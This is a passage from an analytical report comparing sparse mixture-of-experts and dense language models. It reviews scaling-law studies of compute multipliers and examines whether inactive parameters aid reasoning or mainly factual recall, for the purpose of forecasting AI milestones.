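*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2026) found no such drift, although it instead varied how computation was split between the experts and the rest of the model, which changed the ratio of total to active parameters. The researchers trained more than 670 sparse models with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Each model had 288 experts and used eight of them for each token. At all six budgets, the loss was close to its minimum at ratios between 18 and 25. DeepSeek-V3 is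 at the lower end of this range and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 33, is well above it.

Wan and colleagues caution that their best values apply only to this choice of experts and that using the range beyond the tested budgets is an extrapolation. A developer could still gain from adding more experts, as in Abnar's experiments. The finding gives forecasters a reason not to assume that sparsity ratios must keep rising with compute.

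### A compute multiplier that grows

The most direct measurement of the multiplier comes from *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by the Ling team at the Chinese company Ant Group. The team, which calls the multiplier "efficiency leverage", trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, at compute budgets up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

They first searched for the best learning rate, batch size and balance between model size and data, separately for dense and sparse models. A sparse model trained with settings chosen for dense ones could look worse than it is. At 10²⁰ FLOP, their formulas give an optimal training length of about 22 billion tokens for a dense model and 34 billion for a sparse one. They then trained each model on more than three times its optimal number of tokens, since developers usually train past that point.

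The multiplier rose with both sparsity and compute, and the researchers fitted this law:

multiplier = Â^(a + d log C + γ(log G)² + β log G)

C is training compute and G is granularity, defined here as twice the width of the model's token vector divided by the width of an expert. Â is the share of experts that are active plus about 0.016, a correction that makes the gains from sparsity level off when sparsity is extreme. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. The paper doesn't specify the bases of the logarithms, but base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduce its results.

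For a model with 3.4 per cent of its experts active and a granularity of 12, the exponent at 10²² FLOP is 1.23 − 1.67 + 0.21 − 0.42, or −0.65. Raising Â, which is 0.050, to that power gives a multiplier of about 7. Because d is negative, every tenfold increase in compute raises this design's multiplier by about a quarter.

Tian and colleagues tested the prediction with two larger models. The sparse one, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active parameters, and the dense one has 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The sparse model finished with a slightly lower loss and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks. By the rule of six, it used 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP and the dense model used 3.7 × 10²², so the multiplier was at least 7.2.

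This is a good test because it uses far more compute than the experiments behind the law. But it compares only one pair of models, built by a company that was developing its next models on the same design. It also confirms the size of the multiplier at only one compute budget, so the claim that the multiplier grows with scale still depends mainly on the smaller runs.

### The multipliers side by side

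The table gives multipliers from the three studies that allow one to be calculated. Only the last row is a direct measurement, and the others come from fitted scaling laws, at sizes and budgets within the range of the experiments.

| Study and model | Sparsity ratio | Compute of the sparse model | Training tokens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, 17 million active parameters, 128 experts | 49 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 130 billion | 8.2 |
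| Clark and colleagues, 1.3 billion active parameters, 128 experts | 40 | 1.0 × 10²¹ FLOP | 130 billion | 3.6 |
| Abnar and colleagues, 90% of experts inactive | 7 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 37 billion | 3.3 |
| Abnar and colleagues, 95% of experts inactive | 15 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 49 billion | 5 |
| Tian and colleagues, design of Ling-mini-beta | about 21 | 10²⁰ FLOP | over 100 billion | 4.4 |
| Tian and colleagues, Ling-mini-beta | 21 | 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 trillion | at least 7.2 |

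The sizes of the multipliers are not strictly comparable across studies, because the dense models differ. Clark's dense models trained on the same 130 billion tokens as the sparse ones, Abnar's were the best size for their budget, and Tian's trained for longer than was optimal. Trends within a study are more informative. Clark's multiplier falls by more than half as the model grows, while Tian's rises with compute.

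The multipliers also count only arithmetic. Abnar and colleagues note that their analysis leaves out the overhead from memory and from communication between chips, which could increase with sparsity. A sevenfold saving in FLOP could therefore be a smaller saving in money or chip time.

### Tokens, expert size and routing

Differences in the amount of training data probably explain most of the disagreement over whether the advantage grows or shrinks. Clark's larger models had fewer tokens per parameter, while the later studies gave larger models more data. Tian's formulas also show that the optimal number of training tokens is higher for sparse models than for dense ones, and that the difference widens with compute. Training every model on the same number of tokens therefore disadvantages large sparse models the most.

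Expert size changes the level of the multiplier more than its trend. In Tian's law, using smaller experts, with a granularity of 12 instead of 2, raises the multiplier at 10²² FLOP from 5.1 to 7.0, and by the same proportion at any other budget. The multiplier grows with compute even at a granularity of 2. Clark's experts were four times as wide, relative to the model, as the widest in Tian's granularity tests, so their size may still have hurt the models' performance in a way these tests couldn't detect.

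The later studies disagree about how small experts should be. Tian and colleagues found that the loss rises again when experts become too small, with the best granularity at around 12, and they note that this contrasts with Krajewski and colleagues' findings. Part of the confusion comes from different definitions of granularity, since a granularity of 12 by Tian's definition is 24 by Krajewski's.

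Routing also matters. Clark's three routing methods used the same data and experts of the same size, yet their predicted limits differ elevenfold. Tian and colleagues found that poorly balanced routing made models worse and shifted the best design towards larger experts. Better routers could therefore account for some of the improvement since 2022. Each factor's share remains uncertain because no study here varies tokens, expert size and routing together in one set of large models.

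We can roughly check these laws against DeepSeek-V3. Its dense equivalent, estimated at about 350 billion parameters from the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, implies a multiplier of 9.5, while Clark's S-BASE law gives 1.7. If the multiplier depends on tokens per parameter rather than size, we should apply Clark's law at 325 million parameters, where Clark's models had 400 tokens per parameter, as DeepSeek-V3 did. The law then gives 3.5. Tian's newer law, with DeepSeek-V3's expert size and compute, gives about 12. This is much closer to 9.5, although differences in training data also contribute to that figure.

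### The shape of the formula

Outside the range of the experiments, each law's predictions depend largely on its form. Clark's law implies a size limit whenever c is positive. Abnar's includes a reduction in loss that neither size nor data can remove, and Tian's multiplier rises indefinitely as long as d is negative. All three can fit small models well and still give completely different predictions for large ones.

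Mathematical theory might seem a way out. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derived an upper bound on a sparse model's error from assumptions about the data and the router. In simplified form, it is:

error ≤ N^(−2β/d) + N/n + R/n

Here N is the number of active parameters, n the number of training examples, d the dimension of the data and β a measure of the smoothness of the pattern to be learned. The bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. R is the penalty for having to learn which experts to use, and it grows slowly with the number of experts. Doubling that number from 256 to 512, with eight active, raises R by about 16 per cent.

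The exponents are the same as for a dense network with N parameters, but they come from an upper bound on the error, so they don't establish that dense and sparse models with equal active parameters should count alike, with a small penalty for routing. A sparse model can do much better than the bound, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki describes the result as a conservative baseline that leaves out the benefits of experts specialising. The theory also uses squared error, whereas language models train on a different loss. It is therefore compatible with every multiplier in the table.

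### From the experiments to a frontier training run

The largest controlled comparison among these studies is the Ling pair, whose sparse model took 5.1 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 1,900 times as much. The online projection of model sizes from 2023 to 2031 puts the largest run of 2026 at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 250,000 times as much as the sparse Ling model. It puts that run's active parameter count at 1.3 trillion, which is above Clark's highest limit.

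| Assumption | Multiplier at 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | Equivalent dense training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Experts stop helping at 937 billion active parameters | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The multiplier stays at 7 | 7 | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| The multiplier grows by Tian's law | 22 | 2.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

If effective compute grows 30-fold every two years, moving from the first assumption to the second brings a forecast forward by about 14 months, and moving from the second to the third brings it forward by another eight months. The first assumption looks the least likely because it depends heavily on the fixed training length. A multiplier of 22 isn't well supported either, since it requires a trend from small runs to continue over another five orders of magnitude.

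Forecasters can avoid much of this uncertainty by starting from a recent sparse model instead of a dense one, because they then need to know only how the multiplier changes from now on. Suppose training compute rises tenfold and developers split the increase evenly between active parameters and data. Effective compute then rises about 8-fold under Clark's law, tenfold if the multiplier stays constant, and 12.5-fold under Tian's law. After a thousandfold increase in compute, the highest estimate is about four times the lowest, compared with 22 times for a forecaster who starts from a dense model.

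## Whether unused parameters add reasoning or mainly knowledge

The compute multiplier compares dense and sparse models by their loss. Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, so two models with the same loss can have very different strengths and may not be equally good at mathematics.

Suppose one token in 20 depends on recalling a fact, and another one in 20 depends on reasoning. A sparse model has a loss of 2 on the fact tokens and 3 on the reasoning tokens, and a dense model has the reverse. If they do equally well on all other tokens, their overall losses are identical, but the sparse model will probably reach a trivia milestone first and the dense model a mathematics milestone. The right way to count a sparse model may therefore depend on the milestone being forecast.

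### A graph problem that experts can't solve

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues argued in *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) that extra experts mainly help a model memorise. They supported this with experiments and two mathematical results.

The result on reasoning concerns a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. The model reads a list of the lines and must decide whether a path of exactly two lines connects two given points, which means that some third point is joined to both.

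In a one-layer transformer, attention gathers the input into a vector, and the feed-forward part computes the answer from it. If the vector is too short to hold enough information about the lines, the feed-forward part can't recover what is missing, whether it is one dense network or a thousand experts. The model's width, which is the length of its vectors, therefore has to grow almost in proportion to the number of points. A dense model whose width equals the number of points can solve the problem.

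A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a sparse model with 64 experts is about an eighth as wide as a dense model of the same total size. With enough experts, the sparse model becomes too narrow to solve the problem, while the dense model can still solve it.

A dense model as narrow as the sparse one would also fail, so the proof gives no reason to treat a sparse model as smaller than its active parameter count. The proof also applies only to one-layer models that answer in a single step, while DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and can write out intermediate steps.

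### Memorising with few active parameters

For memorisation, Jelassi and colleagues considered n random sequences, each with an arbitrary yes-or-no label. A dense model needs about n parameters to store the labels, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets of labels and each parameter holds only a few bits. A sparse model also needs about n parameters in total, but its router can divide the sequences among K experts. If m is the model's width, it needs roughly this many active parameters:

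active parameters ≈ n/K + K × m

The first term is the number of sequences per expert, and the second is the number of parameters in the router. With a billion sequences, a width of 1,000 and 1,000 experts, each term is a million. The sparse model would need about 2 million active parameters, compared with a billion for the dense one. The formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Experiments on small models showed the same contrast. The researchers trained 12-layer models to memorise invented phone books of 100,000 to 3 million entries, and recorded the largest book each could recite with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Sparse models memorised as much as dense ones with the same total parameter count, even when each token used only two of 64 experts. One sparse model with 42 million active parameters did better than a dense model with ten times as many parameters.

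In another experiment, the researchers trained models on a million graphs and asked them for the shortest path between two points in new graphs with 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did.

### The same contrast in language models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained 20-layer language models on about 65 billion tokens, one set on general text and another on mathematics. Most of the sparse models had 8 to 64 experts, with two active for each token. The sparse models roughly matched dense ones with the same total parameter count on five tests of world knowledge, but did worse than them on nine tests of common sense and five of mathematics.

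This comparison favors the dense models. All the models were trained on about the same amount of text, so a dense model used far more computation than a sparse model of the same total size. The result shows that an inactive parameter adds less to reasoning than an active one, but it doesn't show that an inactive parameter adds nothing.

Jelassi and colleagues also compared sparse and dense models with equal perplexity, a measure that rises and falls with loss. The sparse models did better on world knowledge and about as well on reasoning. On this evidence, a dense equivalent based on loss would be about right for a reasoning milestone but too low for a knowledge milestone.

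The models also showed signs of memorisation in mathematics. After one pass through a set of practice problems, they did better on 6,319 of those problems than on comparable test problems. Above 159 million parameters, this gap was larger for sparse models than for dense ones of the same total size.

### The best sparsity for mathematics and code

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) ran a more detailed test in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*. They trained 16-layer models of three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 of them active for each token. Every model trained on 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics.

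Adding experts at a fixed active parameter count always lowered the pretraining loss. It also improved results on TriviaQA, a trivia test, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K and GSM-Plus, two sets of mathematical word problems, performance first improved and then got worse as experts were added, even though the pretraining loss was still falling.

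On word problems, sparser designs did better in models with few active parameters, but denser designs overtook them as the active parameter count rose. A second set of models, trained mostly on Python code, showed the same pattern on the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest two causes. Reasoning may need more arithmetic per token, and adding experts without adding data leaves each expert with too little training. Accuracy on the word problems peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter. With 125 billion tokens, that is about 6 billion parameters, or roughly 64 experts per layer in a model of their middle width. With 256 experts per layer, a model of the same width has about 26 billion parameters and only about five tokens per parameter.

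The large open models trained at close to the ratio of tokens to total parameters that worked best in these experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used 22 tokens per total parameter and DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 21. The decline in mathematics may therefore not affect them, although the best ratio was measured on small models and could be different at their scale. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more training data could make sparser models the better choice, even for reasoning.

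They also found that changing the learning rate or the starting values of the parameters could produce a similar gap between loss and reasoning, so sparsity is only one reason two models with equal loss can perform differently in mathematics.

### Equal loss and reading comprehension

Abnar and colleagues compared their dense and sparse models on standard tests as well as on loss. At equal loss, the models did about equally well on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, however sparse they were. On reading comprehension, though, sparser models did worse than denser ones with the same loss. In SQuAD, for example, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, so stored facts help less.

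The researchers suspect that sparser models did worse because they do less arithmetic per token, but say this needs further analysis. They also warn that the small scale of their experiments may have affected the results.

At equal loss, Jelassi's sparse models did better than dense models on world knowledge, but Abnar's did not. The training text may explain the difference. Jelassi and colleagues included Wikipedia and the training portions of the tests, which would reward a model for memorising them, while Abnar and colleagues used a broad mixture dominated by web pages.

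### Equal parameters, compute and data

Jelassi's sparse models used less computation than dense ones of the same total size. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* removes this disadvantage by training sparse models on more text. After searching for a good sparse design, its researchers trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and over 50 with about 7 billion.

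At 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, sparse models had a lower error than the dense model when about 15 to 48 per cent of their parameters were active. The best share was about 20 per cent, a sparsity ratio of 5, for both the 2-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models. At that ratio, the 2-billion-parameter sparse model's error was 0.486 bits per character, about 1.3 per cent below the dense model's, but it had trained on 4.6 times as much text.

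The researchers also kept the amount of distinct text equal by training the sparse models on the same text several times. The repetition raised the sparse models' error only slightly, and the researchers report that these models still beat the dense ones.

The test scores are less conclusive because the published comparison uses a dense model with nearly twice the compute. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter models' scores after fine-tuning, in per cent, on five of the 16 tests.

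| Test | Dense, 5.45 × 10²¹ FLOP | Sparse, new text, 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOP | Sparse, repeated text, 2.86 × 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| GAOKAO-Math24 (Chinese exam mathematics) | 9.9 | 15.7 | 9.1 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

With new text, the sparse model beat the dense one on 12 of the 16 tests, including both mathematics tests, despite using about half the compute. It had trained on about 316 billion tokens, and the dense model on 130 billion. A moderately sparse model can therefore improve in mathematics as well as knowledge if its developer uses the saved compute to train it on more text.

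With repeated text, the sparse model did worse than the dense one on 11 tests, better on four and the same on one. Its MMLU score was no better than guessing among four options. The researchers conclude that repetition harms knowledge but hardly affects reasoning. However, that conclusion depends heavily on the jump in the MuSR score, since scores fell on the other two reasoning tests and both mathematics tests. Because the dense model had more compute, the results neither refute nor support the claim that sparse models do better with equal resources.

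The sparser models, with less than 20 per cent of their parameters active, scored lower than the dense model in every category before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, they scored higher on knowledge but still clearly lower in mathematics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 3 per cent of its parameters active, is far outside the range of these experiments.

### What each study held equal

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they hold different things equal.

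| Study | Held equal | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | total parameters, tokens | about equal | dense better |
| Jelassi and colleagues | loss | sparse better | about equal |
| Nakamura and colleagues | active parameters, tokens | sparser better | medium sparsity best in larger models |
| Abnar and colleagues | loss | about equal | denser better on reading comprehension |
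| *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, new text | total parameters; dense model had twice the compute | sparse better on 3 of 4 tests | sparse better on 2 of 3 tests, and on both mathematics tests |

The studies also classify tests differently. Nakamura and colleagues treat HellaSwag as a memorisation test, while Jelassi and colleagues include it in the common-sense tests they use to judge reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues place Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, under world knowledge, but the equal-resources comparison lists a test of that name under reasoning for its pretrained models. It is therefore safer to compare results for a named test than results for "reasoning" as a whole.

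The evidence is strongest for factual recall, where total parameters clearly matter. Inactive parameters can also help with reasoning, but they help less, and only if the model has enough active parameters and training data.

### Why the success of sparse reasoning models doesn't settle the question

The leading open reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 are sparse, whereas we might expect dense models to lead in mathematics and programming if extra experts added only knowledge. Nakamura and colleagues also list Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro among the flagship systems that use a mixture of experts. Sparsity therefore doesn't prevent strong reasoning, but these examples don't show how well a dense model would have done with the same resources.

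Answering that would take a dense twin, trained by the same developer on the same data. Its size would depend on what the developer wanted to hold equal. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the main options would be:

| Dense twin | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same active parameters and text | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Same compute, 20 tokens per parameter | about 280 billion | about 5.7 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
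| Same total parameters and compute | 1.6 trillion | about 1 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Same total parameters and text | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

V4-Pro would probably beat the 49-billion-parameter twin and lose to the twin with 33 times its compute. The 280-billion-parameter twin is the most useful comparison for a forecaster who counts compute, because it uses the same amount as V4-Pro and divides it sensibly between model size and training data.

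DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are a poor substitute for a matched pair because DeepSeek and Meta used different training data. Still, DeepSeek-V3's lower reading comprehension score fits Abnar's finding.

### More computation per answer

Parameter counts and pretraining compute also leave out the computation a model does while answering. DeepSeek-V3 has far fewer active parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, so it can write almost 11,000 tokens with the arithmetic Llama needs for 1,000. If it uses the extra tokens to work through a problem step by step, it can make up for doing less arithmetic on each token. Memory requirements may reduce this advantage in practice.

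The graph argument is also weaker when a model writes out its reasoning. The proof limits what a one-layer model can work out in a single pass, but each written token takes another pass, and later passes can use the earlier results. The model could therefore check one possible intermediate point at a time.

Experiments on this point give mixed results. Abnar and colleagues prompted their models to reason in writing and controlled answer length. This helped sparse models more than dense ones with a similar active parameter count, which suggests that extra computation can close some of the gap.

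Nakamura and colleagues had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. They also trained the models on GSM8K problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that generates several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above their average. Both methods raised accuracy, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with a medium number.

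These findings are compatible, since sparse models can gain more from written reasoning than dense models with the same arithmetic per token, even though a medium level of sparsity is best. Voting over 128 short answers also differs from writing one long solution, because the separate answers cannot build on one another. Training on a single set of school-level problems is a limited test of what large-scale reinforcement learning can do.

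Reinforcement learning also makes released models harder to compare. If a sparse model has had much more of this training than a dense one, its better mathematics scores may have little to do with its experts. Sparsity could still contribute indirectly by reducing the compute needed to generate practice answers. The sparse model could then reason well even if its inactive parameters had added only knowledge.

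### Three kinds of milestone

For a milestone in factual recall, such as a given score on questions about obscure people and places, total parameters are the best simple count. Li's test of rare facts also supports this, since total parameters predicted sparse models' scores better than active parameters did. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 could count as a dense model of up to 671 billion parameters, rather than the roughly 350 billion suggested by its loss. The developer still has to provide enough varied text, because a model can't store facts missing from its training data, and repeating the same text lowered knowledge scores in the equal-resources experiments.

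For mathematics or coding, training compute and a dense equivalent based on loss are better guides, but forecasters should also check training tokens per total parameter. The online projection of model sizes from 2023 to 2031 implies about 17 tokens per parameter in 2026, 9 in 2027, 1.8 in 2028 and 0.5 in 2031, including repeated text. If 20 remains the best ratio for mathematics, dense equivalents would overstate how well the later models reason. DeepSeek-V3 expanded to 100 trillion parameters without more data would have only 0.15 tokens per parameter. It might recall more facts, but would be unlikely to reach a mathematics milestone.

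Long autonomous tasks, such as building and testing software over several hours, are the hardest to connect to either count, and none of these four studies includes one. Such tasks require recall, reasoning and careful reading of a growing record of earlier work. The reading comprehension results suggest that very sparse models could be weaker at this kind of reading. Small differences in accuracy also have a large effect over many steps. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in 37 per cent of attempts, while one at 99.5 per cent succeeds in 61 per cent.

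On the other hand, a sparse model uses less compute per token, so it can use more tokens to check its work or start again. Reinforcement learning on such tasks may also matter more than either parameter count. For these milestones, a forecaster should start from measured results such as METR's time horizons and use the active and total parameter counts mainly to estimate the cost of an attempt.
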